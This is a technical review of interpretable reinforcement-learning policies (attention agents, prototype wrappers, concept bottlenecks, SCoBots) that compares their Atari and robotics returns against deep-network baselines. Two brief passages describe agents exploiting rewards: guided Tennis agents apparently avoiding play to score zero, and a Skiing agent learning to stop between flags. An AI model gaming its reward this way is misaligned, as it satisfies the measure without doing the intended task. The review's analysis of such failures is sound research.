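Concept labels give the correct value of each concept in a given frame. A simulator can produce them with almost no extra work, because it already stores the position of every object. A robot with a camera has no such record, and if a person needs five seconds per label, 10,000 labels take about 14 hours. The most useful measurement is the return at several different label counts, which some studies of concept bottlenecks report.

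An object extractor can completely hide a tree's performance cost if the comparison gives object lists only to the tree. In a hypothetical game where random play scores 0, a network scores 4,000 from pixels and 5,000 from object lists, while a tree scores 4,000 from object lists. The tree matches the pixel network, so it appears to have no performance cost. Compared with the network that also uses object lists, its performance cost is 0.2, or 20% of that network's score.

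Many interpretable methods need a teacher. In the works that Saulières lists, 17 of the 27 tree methods and 5 of the 8 program methods imitate an existing policy instead of learning directly. Some methods also need the teacher throughout training, to supply the right action in states that the copy reaches but the teacher would not. Dispoto and colleagues consider this the main drawback of several well-known methods, and designed theirs to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Supplying these extra answers is a much greater burden for a human expert than for a trained network.

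One way to include the teacher is to measure the compute-equivalent cost, which is the computation a transparent design needs to match an unconstrained one, divided by the computation the unconstrained one needed. If a network reaches a return of 1,000 after 40 hours of computation, and a tree matches it after 20 more hours of copying the network, the tree's performance cost is 0 but its compute-equivalent cost is 60/40, or 1.5. The tree may offset some of the extra computation later if it takes less computation to run.

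A purpose-built language can contain much of the solution. For the racing simulator TORCS, Verma and colleagues supplied a program outline, called a sketch, that limited the search to programs that switch among PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas based on the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. The search had to find only the constants and the conditions for switching. Without the sketch, it found no program within the 12-hour limit that could complete the race. Without the teacher, it succeeded only on the easier of two tracks, with lap times twice as long. The result therefore depended on both the sketch and the teacher.

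Human pruning and reward shaping are easy to overlook. A designer may delete rules that look wrong, or add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up a key before opening a door. If only the transparent policy gets this help, the comparison partly measures the designer's knowledge of the game. Pruning can also distort the result if the designer keeps whichever version scores best on the test episodes.

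These costs have no common unit. A study can convert hours of labelling into hours of computation only by pricing both, and prices differ between a university and a company. It is simpler to set the same limit on each resource for interpretable and black-box policies, let developers use it as they like, and compare the policies' returns.

### The engineering behind deep networks

Defenders of transparent policies can reply that deep networks also depend on uncounted work. Glanois and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, is hard to train and often produces results that are hard to replicate. Convolutional filters encode a human idea about images, and PPO's score on robot tasks depends noticeably on its clipping parameter. Researchers who count the hours a designer spent on a tree's features should also count those spent tuning the network.

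Neural networks can also be hard to verify after training. Verma and colleagues used automatic tools to prove limits on how sharply their program's actions could change. They judged that the network verifiers of 2018 couldn't check their neural driver, which had three layers of 600 units each, in a reasonable time. Where a developer must prove such limits before using a policy, the comparison should include the difficulty of verification.

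The reply is fair, but the work of developing a general algorithm can be reused across tasks, while a transparent method may need a new concept list or program sketch for each one. Schulman and colleagues ran one algorithm on 49 Atari games. Suppose a general network method takes 1,000 hours to develop and one hour to apply to each game, while a transparent method takes 50 hours per game. For one game, the transparent method takes 50 hours and the network method 1,001. The totals are about equal at 20 games, and for 49 games the network method takes 1,049 hours and the transparent method 2,450.

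This calculation would change if designers could reuse the readable parts. Glanois and colleagues cite researchers who argue that one symbolic model can serve many problems, with a few new object types and rules for each, but say this claim still needs evidence.

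## Attention and prototype policies: high scores with most of the network still opaque

Attention and prototype policies take pixels as input and avoid most of the task-by-task work that trees and programs need. A designer can apply the same architecture to dozens of games without writing a concept list or an object extractor for each one. The papers that introduced these policies often report no loss of performance, or even a gain. But the designs make only one step of the policy readable and leave the rest to an ordinary deep network, so performance may hold up only because the readable step hardly constrains the network.

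### An attention bottleneck on 57 Atari games

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known attention agent. The DeepMind team trained a separate copy for each of 57 Atari games. At every step, the agent performs the following calculation.

1. A convolutional network with a memory, called the vision core, turns the frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the location's key, which is used for matching. The other 120 form its value, the content that the agent can use.
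2. The agent attaches 64 fixed numbers, called the spatial basis, to the key and the value at each location. They come from sine and cosine waves drawn across the screen, and they encode where the location is.
3. A second memory network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps a running summary of the episode. From its state at the previous step, a small network computes four queries of 72 numbers each.
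4. For each query, the agent multiplies the query's numbers by those in a location's key and adds up the products, which gives the location a match score. The softmax function turns the 540 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention map.
5. The agent multiplies each location's value by its weight and adds up the results over the whole grid. The four sums, called answers, go to the LSTM, and a small output network then chooses the action.

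The four answers contain 736 numbers, about 1% of the 69,120 in the grid. Summing the values over the grid would normally erase all information about position. The spatial basis prevents this by including the coordinates of the attended location in each answer, along with its content. A query can match on content (such as an enemy anywhere on the screen), position (such as whatever is just ahead of the player's car), or both.

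The attention agent reached a median human-normalised score of 407.1% and a mean of 1,649.0%. A feedforward network, which has no memory, reached 284.5% and 1,479.5%. A network with an LSTM but no attention reached 45.0% and 1,222.0%.

The attention agent had a clearly higher median score than the feedforward network, but it scored higher on 26 games, lower on 26 and the same on five, so its median performance cost per game was zero. The differences were often huge in both directions. On Chopper Command, the attention agent scored 12.3% and the feedforward network 5,885.2%, a performance cost of almost 1. On Seaquest, the attention agent scored 546.5% and the feedforward network 8.5%.

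Some of these differences probably come from luck in training. In another experiment in the same paper, an attention agent of the same design scored only 28.2% on Seaquest. The main score table gives one figure per game and agent and doesn't report the spread over training runs, so readers can't tell which of the large gaps would recur.

The baselines are also a poor match for the attention agent. Both use a deeper vision network of a different type, without the memory that the attention agent's vision core has, so the comparison mixes the effects of the bottleneck and the different network. The LSTM baseline should have been the closer match, because the attention agent has an LSTM too, but it scored below 30% on 29 of the 57 games. On Pong it scored 2.0%, while the feedforward baseline and the attention agent both scored 118.1%. Adding a memory shouldn't make a network so much worse, which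 suggests that the LSTM baseline's training failed on many games.

Mott and colleagues also trained single agents to play all the games. The median was 26.4% with attention and 31.7% for the feedforward network, so attention no longer had the higher median.

A further experiment tested whether the queries need to come from the LSTM. One variant used the same learned queries at every step, and another dropped the queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. Over seven games, the median score was 541.1% for the original design, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% without queries. Both variants did worse than the original on five games, about as well on Enduro and better on Seaquest. This is good evidence that attention works better when the agent's memory directs it. All three agents have the bottleneck, so the experiment doesn't measure how the bottleneck affects performance.

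### Adding attention to an otherwise unchanged network

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison by inserting an attention module into a standard Atari network, between its convolutional layers and the layers that choose the action, and changing nothing else. The module multiplies the features at each location by a weight but keeps the locations separate. They trained both networks with PPO for 50 million steps on six games, using five random seeds, and tested each agent over 8,192 runs.

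They also tried a version that sums the weighted features over the whole image, as the DeepMind agent does, but without a spatial basis. The table gives the average scores.

| Game | Standard network | With attention | With attention and summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 |
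| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 |

Attention without summing scored at least as well as the standard network on five games and only slightly worse on BeamRider. Its large gain on Space Invaders is unreliable because the scores there varied by more than their average. Attention with summing scored lower than the standard network on every game, with a performance loss of 0.16 on Breakout and 0.42 on Seaquest.

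The module that didn't reduce performance is barely a bottleneck, since every location still reaches the next layer, which can amplify a weak signal. The summed version forces the agent to rely on the highlighted regions, and it performed worse. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that summing discards information about where things are, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout. The summed version also has only a seventh as many trainable parameters, which may explain part of the loss. The researchers didn't test whether a spatial basis would restore the score.

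Adding an attention module can also lower scores. Nikulin and colleagues rebuilt an earlier design without its memory, and it scored below the standard network on all six games, with only 701 points on BeamRider. Their own "dense" variant, in which each weight covers a smaller patch of the screen, produced much sharper maps but earned lower rewards.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found a similar trade-off. Their network first cuts the image into patches that don't overlap, so that each attention weight belongs to exactly one patch. After applying the weights, it passes the result through ordinary overlapping layers, which are not interpretable. They trained several versions for 50 million frames per game on 57 Atari games. The results table appears to have the median and mean swapped for these runs, because a few enormous scores usually pull the Atari mean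 far above the median. If so, the baseline had a median of about 140%, the interpretable first stage alone 134%, and the full design 157%. The first stage therefore scored slightly lower than the baseline, and the layers after it more than made up the difference.

They also report a mean of 1,970% for their design on six games, compared with 1,797% for the DeepMind agent. The two agents used different training methods, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of attention.

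### What an attention map leaves out

The layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list imply that their agent has more than two million trainable parameters. The attention step has none, because matching, softmax and summing are fixed operations. All the parameters are in the vision core, the query network, the LSTM and the output layers, and the attention map does not let a reader inspect any of these components.

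In the attention maps of Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders agent, two bright spots follow the ship, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one of these spots, which the paper calls tripwires, the ship moves the other way. A viewer can see the spot and the dodge, but the rule connecting them is somewhere in the LSTM and output layers and can only be inferred from watching many dodges. The agent's action can also depend on things it stored in memory many frames ago, which the current map doesn't show. The policy is therefore hardly more simulatable than an ordinary network.

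A map can still be useful if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows where the agent's information comes from. The softmax makes this harder to judge by eye. Suppose one location has a match score 5 points higher than each of the other 539. Its weight is then about 148 times any other weight, so it appears as the only bright spot, but it contributes just 148/(148 + 539), or 22%, of the answer. The dark area supplies the other 78%. With a lead of 10 points, the bright spot would contribute 98%.

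Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent depended on the dark areas of its attention map by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and letting the trained agent play on. It kept 88% of its score on Breakout, 89% on Ms Pacman and 98% on Space Invaders, and its score on Seaquest rose to 116% of the original. The uncertainties range from 11 to 29 percentage points, so the agent may have lost a tenth of its score on the first two games, but it clearly didn't depend on the dark areas for most of its play. This is the most convincing test in the paper because it changes the attention directly and measures the effect on the game.

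Their best-known test is more vivid but weaker. They pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest frames at a time and place where no fish ever appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent hadn't just memorised the usual sequence of enemies. However, an ordinary network might react to the fish in the same way, so the test is better evidence about the agent's behaviour than about its attention map. A more direct test would leave the fish in the image, set the attention weights around it to zero and check whether the agent stops shooting.

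A bright spot also may not mark where an object appeared, because it shows where the vision core holds information about that object. Each grid location starts from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels that overlaps its neighbours, and the vision core's memory then mixes each location with the ones around it at every step. After ten steps, information about an object can reach a location 80 pixels away, half the width of the screen.

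A third experiment partly addresses this concern. Mott and colleagues blurred one small area of a frame at a time and measured how much the policy changed. In their Ms Pacman example, the areas that most influenced the action matched one of the four attention maps, and those that most influenced the agent's estimate of future reward matched another. But they blurred only the latest frame, so the test couldn't detect information that had moved across the grid in earlier frames.

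Pham and Cangelosi argue that such displacement is visible in the DeepMind agent's published videos. In one Space Invaders map, the bright spots are above and to the left of the enemies, while in another they are below and to the left. They also list games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, where the agent scores well but they could find no sensible link between the map and the screen. Their evidence is visual inspection of selected frames, and they had a competing design to promote. They say that their own maps are clear in all 57 games, regardless of how well the agent plays. But a map that highlights the same obvious objects for good and bad players may reveal little about why either one acts as it does.

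Nikulin and colleagues evaluated maps by comparing them with recordings of where human players looked, and found a much better match than chance. A close match makes a map plausible to people, but an agent may use different parts of the screen than a person does, so a faithful map could score badly on this test.

Other researchers have also been sceptical. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights are reliable explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen titled their 2019 analysis of saliency maps, or heat maps of importance, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. The tests on the DeepMind agent justify a similarly modest use. Its maps can suggest what the agent relies on, which a researcher can then check by changing the game.

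### Prototypes wrapped around a trained network

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced the most influential prototype policy, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. PW-Net takes a fully trained network, the black box, and replaces only its last layer. The rest of the network, called the encoder, stays frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. The encoder turns each state into a list of roughly 100 numbers.

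A person first chooses one or more example states for each action, such as a sharp left bend for steering left. For every example, a small trainable layer converts the encoder's numbers into a form suited to that comparison. PW-Net then calculates

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the current state and the example after this conversion, and ε is a tiny constant. With ε at 0.00001, the similarity is about 11.5 for an exact match, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.11 at a distance of 3. To get the output for each action, PW-Net multiplies the similarities by weights that a person has fixed in advance and adds them up. A right-hand bend could, for instance, count +1 towards steering and a left-hand bend −1. Only the conversion layers learn, by copying the black box's actions, so PW-Net needs a trained teacher.

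Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net does not perform worse than the black box. Two later papers give figures. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) replace the hand-picked examples with automatically chosen ones. They record what the black box does, train a small network to group states by the action the black box takes, and use the real state nearest each group's central point as the example. They then train PW-Net as before with these examples fixed. The table shows the average returns they report. PW-Net* is a variant that learns its examples and its policy at the same time.

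| Task | Black box | PW-Net | Automatic examples | PW-Net* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| LunarLander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | not reported |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | not reported |

PW-Net and the automatic version score close to the black box on nearly every task. The largest loss is PW-Net's on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. If random play scores about −21, PW-Net's performance loss there is 0.04. Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's Car Racing and Pong scores from the original paper because they couldn't recreate its hand-picked examples, so those two gaps may partly reflect different test runs.

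The Pong result also depends on a weak black box, which scores only 12. Nikulin and colleagues left Pong out of their own experiments because it is relatively easy to train an agent that scores close to the maximum of 21. Matching the weaker network, or beating it by three points, doesn't show that a prototype policy could match a good Pong player.

PW-Net* did much worse than the black box on all four tasks for which the paper gives a score. Vamshi and Yang conclude that choosing examples and learning to act should be separate stages. But *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) had already shown that the two can be combined. Its Shared-PW-Net learns a common pool of examples and assigns them to actions during training. It starts from the centres of clusters of states in which the black box takes a given action, and periodically replaces each learned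 example with the nearest real state. It scored 219.4 on Car Racing, against 218.4 for the black box, and 13.0 on Pong, against 11.9.

With the best settings for Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net scored 219.1 even when its examples started out random, though with two other settings random starts lowered its score by about 5 to 8 points. Borzillo and colleagues also report 112 for PW-Net* on Car Racing, far above the −10 in the later paper. The two papers describe PW-Net* differently, so the name probably refers to two variants. The low scores are therefore evidence against particular ways of training prototypes, not against joint training in general.

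In the same experiments, copying the black box more closely did not reliably raise the return. On Pong, PW-Net chose the same action as the black box 88.9% of the time and scored 10.7, while Shared-PW-Net agreed slightly less often (88.1%) and scored 13.0. On Car Racing, two variants with trainable prototypes copied the black box with average squared errors of 344 and 2.9, yet both scored 112.

### Why the wrapper keeps the score

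PW-Net could be expected to keep the black box's score because it reuses almost all of the original network. In the standard Atari network that Nikulin and colleagues used, the layer that chooses among four actions has 2,052 of the 1,686,693 parameters. Wrapping that network would replace that layer, about 0.1% of the total, and leave all of the visual processing unchanged.

The part that PW-Net replaces is also simple. The black box's last layer only computes weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, after the encoder has done the harder task of recognising the situation. With two actions, the choice depends on whether one weighted sum is above or below a threshold. A comparison with examples can make the same choice by placing the states along that weighted sum, with one example on each side of the threshold, and picking the action of the nearer example. Training the conversion layers adjusts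 where the dividing line between the examples falls.

Vamshi and Yang had no hand-picked examples for PW-Net in HumanoidStandup and Acrobot, so they averaged the encoded states for each action. PW-Net still matched the black box's performance, which suggests that its performance depended mostly on the encoder and little on the exact choice of example.

Keeping the encoder isn't always enough. When Vamshi and Yang used the centres of k-means clusters as examples, the score fell to −1.6 on Car Racing and −423 on LunarLander, even though the encoder was the same. They don't explain why simple averages work on some tasks while cluster centres fail badly on others. Their baselines may also be poorly tuned, since a decision tree in the same comparison also scored −423 on LunarLander, while the tree that Ringer and Tokic distilled for that task scored 233.

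PW-Net loses almost no performance, but this shows only that comparison with examples can replace a network's last layer. PW-Net doesn't test whether a policy can do without an unreadable encoder, which is the harder and more interesting question. Kenny and colleagues describe the method as interpretable by design, while Vamshi and Yang say that it provides post-hoc interpretability.

Both labels have some merit. The similarities determine PW-Net's action, unlike the reasons in an explanation added afterwards. But which states count as similar depends on the encoder, whose workings nobody can interpret. Two bends may look alike to a person but be far apart in the encoder's output because of a detail in the background. A person who sees the nearest example can't tell which features made it the nearest.

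### Whether the examples help people

Prototypes may be useful even if they leave the encoder opaque. Kenny and colleagues report that, in a user study, PW-Net helped people judge when to trust the agent and do better at their task, compared with both black boxes and standard explanations.

Vamshi and Yang ran their own study with 50 people and the Car Racing agent. Half saw the automatically chosen examples. The other half read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations. The car handled the ten ordinary situations well but failed in the other ten, which came from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles.

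The two groups rated the ordinary situations similarly. For the failures, the people who had seen the examples gave lower, more accurate safety ratings, while the other group tended to be too confident. This is useful in practice because people most need an explanation when an agent is about to fail.

Participants predicted whether the car would be safe, not what it would do, so the study doesn't show that they understood how the agent chooses actions. The control group saw no pictures, so a few ordinary screenshots from training might have worked just as well. Someone who saw only plain roads in the examples could reasonably guess that a red obstacle would cause trouble without knowing anything about the similarity calculation.

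Participants also rated how well each example represented its action. They rated the automatic and hand-picked examples about equally for accelerating, and the hand-picked ones slightly higher for the other actions. Automatic selection therefore kept the return and saved a person the work of picking examples, but the examples were slightly less clear.

### Prototypes without an encoder

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, tested a prototype policy in which people can read every part. It controls simulated robots and compares states directly, with no encoder in between. Each of its K examples consists of a state s_i, an action a_i and an importance c_i. In any state s, the policy calculates

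weight of example i = c_i × exp(−τ × squared distance between s and s_i)

average action = (sum of weight × a_i over all examples) / (1 + sum of all weights)

where τ sets how quickly an example loses influence with distance. During training the policy adds random variation to this average in order to explore. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero. If one example has a weight of 9 and the others are close to zero, the robot performs 90% of that example's action. If the state is unlike every example, the robot does almost nothing, and a person can see that the situation is unfamiliar.

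The policy learns directly from the reward, although training also uses a neural network to estimate how good each action was. Gradient descent adjusts the importances and actions. The example states must be ones the robot has visited, so the method chooses them by random search, repeatedly swapping some for others that cover the visited states better.

Akrour and colleagues compared this policy with networks trained by PPO and TRPO on seven tasks, with 25 runs of each method. With the largest number of examples, 20 on the simpler tasks and 40 on the four walking robots, the prototype policy beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, 5 or 10, it lost to both networks on all seven. Akrour and colleagues write that "to gain interpretability we have to sacrifice a bit of performance". Even the smaller policies did well on some hard tasks. A policy with 10 examples learned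 to make the four-legged Ant robot walk, using 378 parameters compared with the networks' 6,544. On Walker2D, however, the robot learned only to keep its balance, even with 40 examples.

They argue that a simple policy does better when it learns from the reward than when it copies a network. A copy's mistakes compound, so the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A simple policy may also need a different strategy from the network's, such as crawling instead of running, which it can't learn from a teacher that never crawls. PW-Net largely avoids both problems because it keeps the teacher's encoder.

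One experiment by Akrour and colleagues measures unusually directly how much return is lost by making the policy readable. They let gradient descent move the example states freely instead of choosing them from real ones. Once they also added a constraint that kept the policy exploring for longer, at least one of the two training methods beat the readable version on each of the four walking robots. But the learned examples were often impossible poses, with limbs passing through each other, and the researchers couldn't relate them to the way the robot moved. Both versions used the same formula for the action, so the loss in return came from requiring real examples and from the harder search needed to find them.

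Part of the performance loss clearly comes from the search for a good policy. After training with 10 examples, the one-legged Hopper relied mainly on three of them, and HalfCheetah on four. Akrour and colleagues could match Hopper's three to pushing off, turning the ankle and landing. But neither robot learned to walk when trained with that few examples from the start. A good policy with three or four examples probably exists for these robots, but the method needed extra examples to find it and a person to remove them afterwards.

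Comparing states directly works for joint angles and speeds, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit images. Two frames of Pong can be almost identical pixel by pixel even when the ball is in different places. They suggest learning a better measure of distance or first extracting a meaningful description of the scene. A learned distance would bring back an opaque step like PW-Net's encoder unless designers could keep it readable.

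## Concept-bottleneck policies: returns, labels and the choice of baseline

A concept-bottleneck policy acts only on a list of named quantities, called concepts, so it does not have to compare raw images. But a person has to choose these concepts and usually has to supply their correct values during training. Several papers report that such policies match or beat ordinary deep networks, but these results depend heavily on how well the researchers trained the ordinary networks.

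### The design and its loss

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes the design for teams of agents. One network turns an agent's observation into estimates of the concepts, such as a teammate's position and orientation. Another network chooses the action using only these estimates. Both learn together by minimising

L = L_RL + λ·L_C

where L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement-learning method such as PPO, and L_C is the total error of the concept estimates. For numbers, the error is the squared difference from the correct value. For yes/no concepts it is the log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily.

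The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to reward. Suppose a change to the network would lower L_RL by 0.02 but raise L_C by 0.01. With λ = 1, the total loss falls by 0.01, so training moves the network towards the change and the concepts become slightly less accurate. With λ = 3, the total loss rises by 0.01, so training moves the network away from the change.

Because the action network receives only the concepts, an incomplete list can lower the return however long the agent trains. For example, an agent that has to catch a ball will do badly if it has no memory of earlier frames and no concept describes where the ball is heading. The design also lets a person intervene by replacing a concept estimate with another value and watching how the agent's behaviour changes.

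### Residual channels and concept leakage

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with incomplete concept lists by adding a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that carries other information from the observation to the action network alongside the concepts. With a wide enough channel, the policy is an ordinary network that also reports some concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues expect a wider channel to make the policy less interpretable, because the action then depends less on the concepts, but they leave a full test to later work.

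Whitening, a transformation that makes a set of numbers uncorrelated, is used to discourage the channel from duplicating the concepts. The whitening is only partial because full whitening tends to disrupt training. Even full whitening would not guarantee that the channel carries no information about the concepts. For example, if x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

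Hidden information can also pass through the concepts themselves, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network estimates the probability that the ball is above the paddle. When the ball is above, the network could output 0.9 if the ball is moving slowly and 0.8 if it is moving fast. A reader would interpret both as "yes", but the action network could use the difference to respond to the ball's speed. Outputting 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds only about 0.12 to the log loss, so with a small λ the extra reward may easily outweigh the penalty.

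A policy with leakage may keep its return only because its concept estimates contain information that the concept names don't describe, so the bottleneck appears to reduce performance less than it does. Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each estimate to a category before the action network receives it. They can also train the concept network on labels alone and freeze it while the action network learns, so that training on reward can't make it encode extra information.

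### Robots playing tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their policies in a game where a team of robots defends a goal against an equal number of attackers. The attackers follow fixed strategies, and only the defenders learn. The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation, averaged over two training seeds, using the best settings found for each method.

| Robots per team | Full concept list | Partial list with residual channel | Ordinary network |
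|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |

The policy with the full list of concepts won far more often than the ordinary network, even though its bottleneck was much narrower. With two robots per team, it passed 13 concept values to the action network, while the ordinary network had 128 unnamed values at the same point.

The most useful concepts were the distance and relative angle to each opponent. The policy won 80% of the two-robot games with only these concepts and 23% without them. The observation already includes every robot's position and orientation, so the network mainly learns from the labels which calculation to make. An ordinary network might have done as well if, unlike the baseline in this comparison, it had received the same distances and angles as inputs or had learned to predict them as an extra task.

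The baseline also seems to have failed to learn the game. On real robots it drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the opponents did. The results are therefore good evidence that concept labels can help training, but they don't show that a bottleneck improves on a well-trained network.

On the real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones, the full-list policy's win rate fell to 25%, compared with 35% for the ordinary network. Each policy played only 20 games, so the difference between five wins and seven is too small to show which was better. When Zabounidis and colleagues had a program overwrite every concept estimate with the correct value, the full-list policy won 95% of its games, which showed that the fault was in the concept estimates rather than in the choice of actions. The same kind of correction didn't help the policy with a residual channel, whose partial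 list lacked the distances and angles.

Grupen reports that concept policies performed about as well as policies without concepts, and uses interventions to study how agents work together. If replacing an agent's estimates about its teammates with zeros lowers the team's reward, the agent was probably coordinating with them. In a capture-the-flag game, Grupen used similar interventions to identify one agent as a defender and another as an attacker. The zeros may create inputs that the agent never saw in training, which could cause part of the drop in reward. Grupen acknowledges this problem and proposes ways to test for it.

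### SCoBots: objects, relations and a tree

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which play Atari with a more fully readable policy.

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
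2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as the horizontal distance between two objects, or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these quantities.

The researchers first train a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, then distil it into the tree. The formulas are fixed and the extractor doesn't learn from the reward, so SCoBots have no learned concept layer through which information could leak.

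People can also guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, and by using the concepts to define additional rewards.

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games for 20 million frames each, with three seeds, and compared them with ordinary convolutional networks trained by PPO for the same number of frames. Their main comparison uses version 5 (v5) of the Atari environments, but they also trained networks on the older version 4 (v4). The table shows average returns.

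| Game | SCoBots, no guidance (v5) | SCoBots, guided (v5) | Network (v5) | Network (v4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
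| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

The guided SCoBots scored higher than the v5 deep networks on seven of the nine games but were clearly worse on Boxing, and they beat the v4 networks on only four games. Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep networks on all nine.

Some of the wins are also over weak baselines. On Seaquest, the guided SCoBots reached about 12% of the human range and the v5 network 4%. In Tennis, the guided agents scored exactly zero in every run, which suggests they may have found a way to avoid playing points. A score of zero would still count as 154% on the human-normalised scale, because the human reference is −8.3.

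### How the baseline changes the result

Kangaroo and Asterix show how much the measured performance loss depends on which network is the baseline. On Kangaroo, random play scores 52, the human reference 3,035 and the guided SCoBots 4,050, so the guided SCoBots' human-normalised score is 100 × (4,050 − 52) / (3,035 − 52), or about 134%. The next table compares this score with those of the two networks and gives the performance loss relative to each.

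| Measure | Kangaroo | Asterix |
|---|---|---|
| Guided SCoBots, human-normalised | 134% | 58% |
| Network on v5, human-normalised | 25% | 23% |
| Network on v4, human-normalised | 444% | 123% |
| Performance cost relative to v5 network | −4.4 | −1.5 |
| Performance cost relative to v4 network | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On Kangaroo, SCoBots' improvement over random play appears to be several times the v5 network's, but it is 70% smaller than the v4 network's.

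The v4 figures are not a fair measure of the performance loss either, because v4 and v5 differ in ways that affect learning. In v5, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising an exact sequence of moves, but it also makes precise control harder. According to Delfosse and colleagues, each action also lasts five frames in their v5 experiments, compared with four in their v4 ones.

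The training rewards also differed. The v4 networks learned from clipped rewards, which count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, while the v5 networks and the SCoBots learned from the actual points. Clipping keeps a few large rewards from dominating the updates. A network with standard Atari settings may train badly without it, since researchers chose many of those settings to work with clipped rewards. Delfosse and colleagues changed all these conditions at once, so their results can't show which one caused the drop.

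The reversal does show that PPO can train a network to score far above 790 on Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues describe the v5 networks as "overall slightly worse" than published ones. That fits most of the nine games, but the Kangaroo score on v5 is about a seventeenth of the v4 score, and the Asterix score about a fifth. A network tuned for v5 might close much of the gap, and SCoBots might also score higher on v4. Without experiments to test these possibilities, we don't know whether using SCoBots instead of an ordinary network lowers or raises performance on these two games.

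Other details leave the comparison uncertain. SCoBots' initial learning rate was four times the networks'. According to the main text, the networks' input was four stacked frames, but the appendix says frame stacking isn't used, without making clear which runs this covers. A single frame doesn't show which way an object is moving, so networks given only one would lack information that SCoBots get from each object's previous position.

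The baseline networks also take pixels as input, while SCoBots take object lists. Delfosse and colleagues trained networks on object lists as teachers for their trees and plotted the networks' scores, but the table of exact returns doesn't list teachers and trees separately.

### What human guidance added

The unguided SCoBots scored 2,777 on Kangaroo, beating the v5 network without extra rewards. Guidance raised the score to 4,050 and changed how the agents played. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The unguided SCoBots and the deep networks never completed the level, while the guided agents always did.

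They received an additional reward that the deep networks did not. It nearly specified the solution, because it rewarded moving left on some floors, right on the others and upwards everywhere, which is the route to the joey.

The effect is even larger in Skiing. The game gives most of its reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so agents struggle to learn which earlier moves led to it. The deep networks scored worse than random play, so performance loss relative to them is not a useful measure. Unguided SCoBots also scored worse than random, but guided SCoBots, which received extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed, reached 83% of the human range.

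Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the Skiing agent only for its position relative to the flags, and it learned to stop between them. They could see this behaviour and knew which concept had produced it, so they could fix the problem by adding a reward for speed. A designer could add similar rewards when training an ordinary network, but would need some way to obtain the positions of the flags.

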